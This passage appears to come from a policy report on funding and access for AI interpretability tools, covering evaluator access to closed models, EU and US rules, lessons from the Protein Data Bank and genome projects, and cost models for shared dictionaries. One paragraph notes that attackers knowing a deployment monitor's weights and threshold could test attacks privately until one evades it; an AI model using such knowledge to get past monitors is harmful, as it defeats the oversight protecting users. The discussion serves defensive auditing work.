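The US National Science Foundation funded NDIF with a $9 million grant. Northeastern University developed the service with the team behind Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an image generator. NDIF also offers smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek R1 models, and anyone can register for a free key. An outsider could therefore use the public dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b or Llama 3.1 8B without owning a GPU. For the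 405B model, they would get the activations but would probably have to train their own dictionary.

Europe has a smaller counterpart that accepts the same NNsight code. *eDIF* (2025) describes a GPU cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers from across Europe tried the cluster in a pilot study.

NDIF hosts only open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed its software, NNsight, to allow any experiment that researchers could run on their own hardware, including changes to the weights. To share a closed model safely, its developer would have to restrict which values users could read, change and save. Auditors who doubted a result also couldn't check it by running the same weights elsewhere, as they can with an open model, because they would have access only to the developer's copy.

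### What evaluators of closed models have received

In 2025 and 2026, outside evaluators' access to closed models was mostly limited to text and often brief. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled by miclchen, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. It had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

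Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a developer that worked with several government and private testers. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, and the deepest technical access was to the ordinary text interface with the safety filters switched off. Switching off the filters helps testers find out what a model can do, but it doesn't give them the activations that a probe or dictionary reads.

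Evaluators gained somewhat more access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and private information about how the company used and monitored them. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact private information or withdraw without the public finding out. More technical access would not make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

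METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, relying mainly on transcripts and messages and not using the models' internals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Activations aren't on that list, although people who can run a model freely may also be able to record them.

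Developers can also reduce the access they give. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before. If a tool depends on a developer's willingness to grant access, its funder could find that it works for one release but not the next.

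### Developers' objections

Developers worry that activations would expose trade secrets. The length of an activation reveals the width of the model, and Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out such details even from token probabilities. Full access to activations could reveal much more. Many steps in a transformer have the form

y = W x

where x is a list of n numbers and W is a table of weights. Someone who can read both x and y for n sufficiently different tokens can in principle solve for every weight in W. For a step that reads a list as long as Gemma 3 27B's residual stream activations, n is 5,376, or roughly 4,000 words of text.

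This method needs both x and y, so it doesn't work for an auditor who sees only one place in the model. A developer could therefore protect itself by offering access to only one late layer, which was enough for most of the gain in Goyal and colleagues' lie detection tests. But with only one layer, the auditor might find it harder to tell whether the developer had swapped the model's responses.

Theft is another concern, and evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its accounts and systems. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May hackers probed METR's systems, apparently seeking access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from private models, though it found no evidence that the attackers had reached that output.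 It has since hired a security lead and added alerts for unusual use.

Neither incident involved weights or activations, but both make the developers' caution easier to understand. They are also a reason to give auditors remote access instead of files. A developer can limit a key's daily use and cancel the key if it is stolen, but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

Publishing a model's features might help people misuse it. The danger is greatest with a deployment's own monitor. If attackers knew its weights and threshold and could compute the model's activations, they could test attacks privately until one got through. Google's probes were already weak against attackers who adapt, so it makes sense to show such details only to auditors who have agreed to keep them secret. Descriptions of a general dictionary seem less dangerous for a closed model, because ordinary users can't switch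 its latents on or off. Users of an open model can, but they can also remove its safeguards by retraining it, which doesn't require a dictionary.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Auditors could have accounts that expire automatically and show only what the task requires, while the developer logs everything they do. The most sensitive work could happen in a supervised room at the developer's offices. More technical options include secure enclaves, which process data while hiding it from the people who run the machine, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights. Both still need to become more efficient for very large models.

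These safeguards also take up the developer's staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate obstacle. They suggest appointing one person to handle requests and agreeing on standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each audit from scratch. The British defence think tank RUSI also recommends shared terms for levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, and argues that security concerns shouldn't block safety-critical evaluations.

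The replies are reasonable, but they rest mostly on comparisons with other industries. Having auditors work on the developer's premises, for example, solves many of the security problems. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a few embedded evaluators, though they may see more, would be less independent than a larger group of outside auditors.

### What the law would require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). They can skip this evaluation only if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's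 wiki).

The code does mention internals. Apollo Research points to an appendix under which in-house evaluators should have activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output) and token scores, "as appropriate". Apollo asks for outside evaluators to get the same access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means. The code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Several of the evaluations in 2025 and 2026 were much shorter.

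The European Commission may get deeper access than private auditors. Its power to demand access to models was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act itself mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. According to Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a draft regulation from March 2026 would add access to the weights and the computers that host the model, inspection of the system's state, and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission could also make a developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

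The Commission could appoint independent experts for this work, so some outside researchers might get to use a dictionary or probe on a closed flagship model. The public might never see the results. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, points out that the draft had no rules on publishing results and no minimum length for an evaluation. He also asks for access to versions of a model without its safety training, because the safeguards can hide its capabilities.

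The United States has no comparable federal law. Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, as a bill that would require audits of leading AI companies. The bill's July text, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), counts unauthorized access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". That would give developers another reason to prefer letting auditors query a model remotely over handing them its weights.

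By December, Congress had three main proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator working inside a company can still be restricted to sending prompts and reading replies. A right to use interpretability tools would have to explicitly include access to the model's activations and permission to run the evaluator's own code on them.

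## What shared scientific facilities in other fields show

Even with a legal right to read a model's activations, somebody would have to pay for shared tools to interpret them, persuade people to contribute, and keep the tools running. Biologists and astronomers have done the same in their own fields for decades. The costs and results of their largest facilities are well documented, though often by people who helped run or fund them.

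### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a free archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 and now holds more than 230,000 structures. Government agencies in the United States, Europe and Asia provide most of its funding. Berman and Burley, who both work at its US centre, trace its history in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (2025).

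At first, scientists deposited their structures voluntarily. By the 1980s it was clear that valuable data could be lost, and the biologist Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned to make deposit a condition of publication. An international committee published guidelines in 1989, 18 years after the archive opened. Most journals then gradually began to require a PDB number for every new structure, and many funders made deposit a condition of their grants.

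The archive later extended the rule to the measurements behind each structure, starting with X-ray data in 2008. Its software could then check a proposed structure against those measurements. Every new structure now gets a validation report, which journal editors and reviewers can read before they accept the paper.

A common file format made the structures easy to reuse, but the archive kept its first format too long. That format dated from 1976 and copied the 80-column layout of punch cards, which limited the number of atoms in a file. A working group in the 1990s designed a replacement without this limit, but the archive didn't make it the master format until 2014.

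In 2023 the US centre processed about 40% of the world's new structures and safeguarded the whole archive. Berman and Burley break down its federal funding:

| Task | Budget | Amount of work | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and processing new structures | $2.8 million | 6,698 structures | $420 |
| Preserving the archive | $2.2 million | 214,070 structures | $10 a year |
| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | 8.2 million internet addresses | 30 cents |

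RCSB PDB assumes that producing a structure costs $100,000 on average, so archiving one adds less than 1% to that cost. From the same assumption, its web page *Impact* estimates that replacing the archive would cost over $20 billion. This estimate is the cost of repeating the work, which could be much more or less than the work's value.

Berman and Burley cite a study of 171 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had structures for about 88% of the drugs' targets, and researchers had used structural information to develop more than 70% of the drugs. Drug companies employ their own structural biologists, so some of these drugs would probably exist without a public archive. But less than 1% of the archive's users now produce structures themselves. The archive was later used to train AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system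 for predicting protein shapes, which nobody could have planned for when the archive opened in 1971.

### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced a nearly complete sequence of human DNA. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The institute and the Department of Energy led the American part of the project, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, led the British part. Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing.

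Because the centres depended on grants, their funders could set conditions. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequences online within 24 hours, whereas the previous US policy had allowed six months. A laboratory that broke the rule could expect the breach to count against its next grant application.

In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome within three years. It stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft, while the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced all the genes that Celera had. In the meantime, Celera sold access to its data and required companies to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute it.

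Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this to measure the effect of the restrictions. She compared 1,682 genes that at first only Celera had sequenced with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications about their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were part of a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

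Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once it became public, and whether genes that stayed restricted longer did worse. Across her tests, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. The effect lasted for years, even though Celera's rights ran for two years at most and everyone knew they would end.

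Williams's estimate doesn't show that Celera did more harm than good, because the company's entry may have sped up the public project, which announced an earlier finishing date soon afterwards. She suggests that a one-off payment to Celera might have kept this benefit without the restrictions. A funder could similarly pay a company to release a dictionary it has already trained.

NHGRI also reports that the number of known disease genes rose from fewer than 100 to more than 1,400 during the project. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so Williams's comparison is better evidence for open release.

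### A reference that fitted some people better than others

Geneticists usually read a person's DNA in short fragments and place each one by matching it to a reference genome. If a fragment differs too much from the reference, the software may misplace or discard it. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* reports that 70% of the original reference came from one person of mixed ancestry, and the rest from 19 others of mostly European ancestry.

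Laboratories everywhere used the human reference genome, so they shared its gaps. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* cites an estimate that the current version lacks up to 10% of the DNA sequence specific to some populations. *The complete and fully-phased diploid genome of a male Han Chinese* warns that such gaps can cause doctors to miss disease-causing mutations. *A draft human pangenome reference* describes a "streetlamp effect", in which researchers can study only what the reference contains. A public dictionary trained on text that contains little about medicine has the same weakness.

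Geneticists responded by adding to the reference. A pangenome combines many people's genomes and records where they agree and differ. The first release, in 2023, covered 47 people. To choose people for the second, Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues (*HPRC2*, 2026) used an algorithm that repeatedly picked the person whose genome would add the largest number of missing common variants. They checked coverage against data from about 440,000 Americans. The first release contained 91.9% of the variants with a frequency of at least 1%, and the second contained 99.4%. Of those with a frequency of at least 0.1%, the second release contained only 83%, up from 62%. The remaining gaps vary with a person's ancestry.

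A shared reference can also serve as the base for a local one. In *An Icelandic pangenome reference*, Holley, Eggertsson and colleagues (2026) added 698 sets of Icelandic chromosomes to the first international pangenome. They reanalysed DNA from 57,630 Icelanders and found 6.17% more variants than they had with a single reference genome. They linked one of these variants to early-onset Parkinson's disease and confirmed the link in British data. Only part of the 6.17% increase came from the Icelandic genomes, because the international pangenome supplied some of it and the researchers also changed their matching software.

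Holley and colleagues say that new file formats and heavier computing had slowed the adoption of pangenomes. Their software accepts existing formats and reports each variant's position on the old reference, so laboratories can use it without replacing everything else. A hospital that adds a small medical dictionary to a public one could similarly keep the public latents' numbers and give its own latents new ones, so that older findings still refer to the right latents.

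### The Sloan Digital Sky Survey

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey began with one telescope in New Mexico and later added another in Chile. Its data cover stars, galaxies, black holes and the gas between stars. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private charity, has paid about 20–25% of each phase's cost, according to Science Philanthropy Alliance's *A Science Philanthropy Success Story*. Universities have paid most of the rest, typically $1 million each over five years. Inside Philanthropy's *In a New Golden Age of Astronomy, Millions to Map the Universe* (2017) put the cost of the fifth phase at $60 million.

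In return, the universities help choose what to observe, and their astronomers see the data a year before the public does. The survey's team estimates that a university pays about $10,000 a year per participant. The arrangement funded an expensive project without charging the public for data, and it gave the paying members a reason to keep the survey useful. Early on, the survey had a faulty camera, delays and higher costs than planned.

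*The Eighteenth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Surveys* (2023) reports that more than 11,000 refereed papers had cited the survey's data by November 2022, and attributes much of this to good documentation. The Science Philanthropy Alliance reported in 2017 that scientists with no formal connection to the survey had produced 80% of the published work using its data.

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey publishes its data in numbered releases, so researchers can state exactly which one they used. *The Twentieth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (Aghakhanloo, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works after 25 years. After improving its software, the team reprocessed the optical data from the survey's current phase and labelled the results with the new version number. It hadn't reprocessed the infrared data, so it directs users to the earlier version of those results.

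Much of the work happens after the observations. The archive has its own computing cluster, which used over 6 million processor-hours in a year. The team updates its tutorials for each release and runs a help desk. Astronomers can run their analysis where the data is stored instead of downloading it, much as researchers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric to study large models remotely.

### A shared error in brain imaging

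Brain-imaging researchers shared their analysis software as well as their data, and an error in a common method affected many studies at once. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes. A common method for finding active regions has three steps:

1. Test each cube and keep those that pass a first threshold.
2. Group neighbouring cubes that passed into clusters.
3. Use a formula to decide whether each cluster is too large to be a coincidence.

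In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this method in three widely used software packages. They took scans of healthy people at rest, divided them into random groups and looked for differences between the groups. Because there were no real differences, about 5% of the comparisons should have found one with the usual settings, but in the worst cases up to 70% did.

Their paper originally said that the findings called some 40,000 studies into question. The researchers later replaced this with a statement that gave no number, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 studies had used the most error-prone setting. The problem was therefore serious but much less widespread than the paper first suggested. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* points out that the cluster test failed only with a low first threshold, and that tests based on the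 strongest activity in a region worked properly. *Cluster failure* (Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues, 2017) adds that the results also depend heavily on the cube size researchers convert their scans to. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) responded to the critics with further tests.

False positives in fMRI studies had other causes besides shared software. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who each wrote their own software could have made this mistake too. A shared package is also easier to repair, provided people can tell which studies used the faulty version. If every study had recorded its software version and threshold in a standard form, researchers would not have had to estimate how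 many were affected.

Interpretability researchers can run this kind of test more easily, since they can give a model random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only one part of a model, or using a copy from partway through training. A publisher could run its dictionary software on such models before every release and publish the number of false findings.

### How far the comparison holds

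These facilities are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often similar projects fail. They also had three advantages that a shared dictionary would have only in part.

First, these facilities study things that stay the same. A protein structure from 1975 is still useful today, and researchers now work out more than 90% of new crystal structures with help from known or predicted ones. A dictionary for an open model stays accurate too, but its value may fall within a year or two as people move to newer models. A process as slow as the PDB's could not produce an agreed file format in that time. A one-year head start for paying members, like the Sloan survey's, would also be too long for dictionaries, since it could take up much of a model's useful life.

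These fields also have an advantage in that no company controls proteins or stars. Celera could restrict its own data, but the public project could sequence the same genes itself. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat the work on a closed flagship model, so a restriction could last as long as the developer wanted. Journal rules worked for proteins because academics need to publish, but they are weaker here because a company can run a private monitor for years without writing a paper.

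The last advantage is agreement about measurement. The PDB can check a structure against X-ray data, and Lucas and colleagues could count how many known variants their pangenome contained. Nobody has a full list of a model's concepts to check a dictionary against, and many latents differ between dictionaries trained with different seeds. Agreement isn't perfect in older fields either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results.

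The comparison with shared scientific facilities is strongest for popular open models such as Gemma 3, whose weights are fixed and available to everyone. For closed models, it supports sharing methods, test problems and labelled text more than sharing dictionaries. Even for open models, a dictionary is unlikely to be as useful as the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The PDB became valuable because thousands of laboratories added structures that others could check, while a single company typically trains a dictionary and outsiders mainly correct the dictionary's descriptions.

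### What carries over

A standard format would be useful even if dictionaries fell out of favour. It should record the model version, the seed and other details that any report of a finding should disclose, along with how the builders rescaled the activations. It should also have room for probes, natural language autoencoders and later tools, because a popular format can stay in use for a long time despite its limits, as the PDB's first format did.

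Journals, conferences and funders could require researchers to deposit the tools behind their published findings. They should probably start early, since the Protein Data Bank (PDB) relied on voluntary deposits for almost two decades. Size isn't a serious obstacle if people deposit dictionaries without the activations used to train them. At four bytes per weight, a sparse autoencoder dictionary with a million latents for Gemma 3 27B takes up about 45 gigabytes. The entire PDB takes up 1.4 terabytes, about as much as 31 of these dictionaries. Google's saved activations for Gemma Scope 2 take up almost 80,000 times as much space as the PDB. The requirement should exempt patient records and the details of live security monitors.

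Dictionaries would also benefit from numbered releases. If someone corrects the label on the "vehicle maintenance" latent that responds to heart valve replacements, the publisher should issue a new version and keep the old one. Readers could then tell whether a study had relied on the wrong label. The publisher should also say which parts it hasn't updated, as the Sloan survey did with its infrared data.

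All of this needs steady funding, because checking deposits, correcting labels and answering questions are continuing jobs. The PDB has had US government support since it opened, whereas Neuronpedia's founder at one point had to pay the site's bills himself. A facility with steady funding can still change its methods. The Sloan Foundation reviews the survey before each new phase, and when other telescopes were about to overtake its imaging, the survey switched entirely to measuring the spectrum of light from stars and galaxies. A funder of interpretability could likewise commit to an archive and its staff for five years at a time, and decide separately whether each new model should get a dictionary.

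## Comparing total costs and deciding who pays

A funder who backs a shared dictionary for five years pays to build it and to update it for each new model. Each hospital or bank that uses it still pays to adapt it to its own data. Alternatively, each could pay for a separate tool. Which option costs less in total depends largely on how many deployments would use the dictionary.

### When sharing is cheaper

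Let F be the cost of the first dictionary, and r the fraction of F needed to refresh it for each new version of the model. There are V versions and N deployments. For each version, a deployment spends either a on adapting the shared dictionary or b on a separate tool. The totals are

cost of sharing = F[1 + r(V − 1)] + N × V × a

cost of separate tools = N × V × b

The first part of the sharing cost stays the same however many deployments there are, and each deployment that joins saves V(b − a). If b is greater than a, sharing is cheaper when

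N > F[1 + r(V − 1)] / [V(b − a)]

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose F is $10 million, r is 0.2, V is 5, a is $50,000 and b is $200,000. The first dictionary and four $2 million refreshes cost $18 million in total. Sharing saves each deployment $150,000 per version, or $750,000 over five versions, so the threshold is 18 / 0.75 = 24 deployments. At 24 deployments, both options cost $24 million. With 100, sharing costs $43 million and separate tools cost $100 million. With 10, sharing costs $20.5 million and separate tools cost $10 million.

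The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Deployments needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Each refresh costs as much as the first dictionary (r = 1) | 67 |
| People stop using the dictionary after two versions | 40 |
| A separate tool costs $100,000 instead of $200,000 | 72 |
| The first dictionary costs $2 million instead of $10 million | 5 |
| A separate tool costs no more than adaptation | No number is enough |

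If every refresh costs as much as a new dictionary, the number of versions doesn't affect the threshold. With r at 0.2, the threshold falls towards 13 as the number of versions grows. Methods for adapting old dictionaries could therefore matter more to a funder than cheaper ways of training the first one.

N includes only deployments of the same model that can read its activations and would use the dictionary. Suppose 100 organisations run the model but only 20 use the dictionary. Sharing then costs $23 million, while 20 separate tools cost $20 million. The funder has to spend most of the $18 million before learning how many organisations will use the dictionary.

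The formula also assumes that a separate tool costs the same for every version. This overstates the cost of probes, because a team that has kept its labelled examples can retrain them cheaply. Suppose the separate tool costs $200,000 for the first version and $40,000 for each of the next four, or $360,000 in total instead of $1 million. If the cost of adaptation falls at the same rate, the threshold goes back up to 67. If adaptation still costs $50,000 per version because somebody has to recheck the dictionary's descriptions each time, the threshold rises to 164.

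### If a probe is as cheap as adaptation

If b equals a, a deployment saves nothing by joining, so the dictionary never recovers its cost, however many deployments join. If b is less than a, every new user adds to the loss. This may well be the usual case for detection, since probes are cheap and usually work at least as well as the dictionary.

The case for sharing then has to rest on discovery or on audits. Let d be the value, per deployment and per version, of the problems that people find with the dictionary and would otherwise have missed. Sharing is worthwhile if

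N × V × (b − a + d) > F[1 + r(V − 1)]

If b equals a and there are 100 deployments, d has to be more than $18 million / 500, or $36,000. The benefit might instead come from preventing one very large failure. If that failure would cost $1 billion, the dictionary would have to lower the probability of the failure by 1.8 percentage points over the five versions.

Nobody has a good estimate of d. A regulator's audit of a popular model could protect all of its users, so even a rare discovery might be worth a great deal. But an SAE didn't reliably help in Anthropic's auditing game, which suggests that d could be close to zero for current dictionaries.

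A different discovery tool might also have a much lower F. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning stage for the natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B would cost about $1,700. Salaries, failed attempts and running the tool would add far more. Even so, a general tool may not have to cost $10 million.

### Why companies may underfund a shared tool

A freely published dictionary is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the publisher can't keep out people who don't pay. Suppose ten companies each have ten deployments of the same open model. With the original figures, a dictionary would cost $18 million and save the companies $75 million in total. But each company would save only $7.5 million, so none would build it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to do it.

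A company with 30 deployments would save $22.5 million and could afford to pay for the entire shared dictionary. It might still choose not to, because its rivals would get the same savings for free.

The US government applies similar reasoning to research in general. In the White House's research budget guidance for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) tell agencies to support work whose benefits are distant, widely spread and hard for a private company to capture. They also want agencies to pay for shared facilities that individual researchers and institutions can't afford.

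The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, applies the argument to AI in *AI Forge* (2026). It says industry underfunds the reliability problems that matter for national security because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. The argument applies less to ordinary product safety, since a misuse probe protects its developer's own service and the developer doesn't have to share it.

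Companies sometimes give general tools away, as Google and Alibaba did with their dictionaries. A company that has already trained a dictionary for its own research can publish it at little extra cost. Outsiders may then correct the dictionary's descriptions or find new uses for it. A free dictionary probably also advertises the services that a company like Goodfire sells.

The developer of an open model also attracts research to that model. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) report that interpretability researchers were concentrating on the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 because outsiders could read its activations. OpenAI had released reasoning models earlier, which Bau and colleagues considered better. OpenAI has since released the weights of its gpt-oss models, so the contrast is now less sharp.

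These benefits help explain why public dictionaries exist for open models. A company has much less reason to release one for a closed flagship model, because outsiders couldn't use it.

Private monitors have a different economic problem, because most of the benefit may go to people other than the buyer. Suppose a monitor costs $200,000 and would prevent $1 million of expected damage from cyberattacks, but only $100,000 of this damage would fall on the company running the model. The company has no financial reason to buy the monitor, even though society would gain $800,000 overall. A free public dictionary wouldn't fix this unless it brought the monitor's cost to the company below $100,000. A legal duty to monitor, or liability for the damage, would be a more direct solution.

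### Proposals for public funding

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has published a detailed set of proposals. A fellow in its policy programme wrote the memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, which recommends that the government:

- fund basic interpretability research and make it a priority in the national AI research plan;
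- sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations, so that they can look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses and then try to fix them;
- prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI.

Suggested ways to fund research include grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if somebody builds one that meets an agreed standard. For a discovery tool, the standard could be the number of hidden problems auditors find with it. The government would then pay only for a tool that worked, and wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether the tool should be a dictionary.

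The preference in government buying would treat a lack of understanding as a cost. Suppose an agency receives a bid of $10 million for an opaque system and one of $11 million for a system that its developer understands better. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the risk of unexpected failures, the second bid wins. This requires a way to rank systems by how interpretable they are, but according to the memo, it may be too early for standard measures. If the ranking relied on description scores, which can be high even for a random model, a company could rank well without understanding its own system.

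Bau and colleagues made their proposals in March 2025, in a submission to the US government as it prepared its AI Action Plan. They work at Northeastern University, Goodfire, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and MIT. They asked for:

- long-term funding for interpretability projects such as NDIF, the remote service for experiments on large models;
- a working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for reading a model's calculations securely;
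- computing resources set aside for interpretability research.

The researchers have a stake in these proposals, since Bau directs NDIF and two of the others helped found organisations that do interpretability work. The practical case for sharing this layer is still good. NDIF describes the computing needed to study large models as impractical for a single institution, and access software stays useful when researchers move from dictionaries to another method.

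Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants public research money and either tax credits or a preference in government purchasing. In *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), the group recommends funding several approaches instead of just one, and doubts that any will give a complete understanding of the most advanced models.

The three proposals mostly concern research, access and standards, which could support both shared dictionaries and private monitors. None of them would have the government buy a large dictionary for a particular model.

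### What the US government has funded

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) took up some of these ideas. It proposes to start a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, include the subject in the next national AI research plan, and hold a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems. In September 2025 the government also listed interpretability among its research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

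The DARPA programme became AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Eight leading AI companies helped choose its research problems at a workshop in January 2026, along with AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) invited universities to describe what they could contribute, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses. It planned several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more.

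The first round of AI Forge limited each project to $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The limit covered salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. Each university could submit one proposal, and teams were expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

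DARPA's priorities don't clearly favour either shared or specific tools. DARPA says that custom expert analysis can't keep up as models grow and their uses multiply, which favours shared methods. But it also wants explanations suited to each user's role and tests based on the tasks the system will perform. One of its research problems is to explain failures without access to a model's internals. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two interpretability goals for the second round: predicting failures early and establishing what caused them. A team could pursue either goal without building a dictionary.

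Other public money supports access to models and computing. Besides giving NDIF its $9 million grant, NSF runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares computing, data and models. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. NSF has offered up to $35 million over as many as five years for an organisation to run NAIRR, and interpretability is one of its stated goals, according to Boston University's summary of the call.

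On the illustrative figures, five versions of a shared dictionary would cost $18 million, which is twice the NDIF grant and 12 times the first-round limit for an AI Forge project. A one-year award is also better suited to inventing a method than to maintaining a tool. It might pay for the first dictionary, but $8 million of the total would be spent on refreshes in later years.

User fees could cover part of this. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to give shared facilities steady operating support and encourage those facilities to charge users and seek contributions from industry. If 100 deployments each paid $36,000 per version, the fees would cover the whole dictionary. Each deployment would then spend $86,000 per version, including adaptation, instead of $200,000. Students and independent auditors should probably have free access, since a fee could keep out the people most likely to find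 mistakes.

Funders also can't be sure that government plans will lead to working tools. According to the Wilson Center, by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Most of the evidence of progress was guidance, requests for information and other paperwork. The national AI research plan, which was supposed to give interpretability a lasting place in federal budgets, seems to be missing. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) refers to an AI plan that the White House science office had still not delivered in August.

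### The case for leaving tools to deployers

A deployer knows things about its own operations that a central funder doesn't. A bank knows how much work a false alarm creates for its staff, and a hospital knows which mistakes its doctors are likely to catch without help. Each can choose a threshold for its own risks and test the monitor on its own data. Deployers also bear the consequences of their own bad choices, so they have a strong reason to drop a tool that doesn't help. A public programme may keep paying for an unhelpful dictionary because the programme's staff or budget depends on it.

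Spending by deployers is also easier to stop. If a hospital changes models after one version, it loses at most the $200,000 it spent on a monitor, and it can probably reuse the labelled examples. The funder of the shared dictionary loses $10 million if everyone changes models that soon. Government buying is slow, so a dictionary bought this way could be out of date when it is delivered. The Wilson Center notes that a startup may need new investment in half the time a first government contract takes.

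Even if tools are left to deployers, a company can build one general dictionary, keep it private and sell its use to many customers, so not everyone has to start from nothing. With 40 customers, each one's share of the $18 million is $90,000 per version. Adding $50,000 for adaptation brings the cost to $140,000, so the vendor could charge anything between that and $200,000 and still save its customers money. Investors would take the risk that few customers sign up. If no vendor thinks the business is worth trying, that may be a sign that the dictionary isn't worth its cost.

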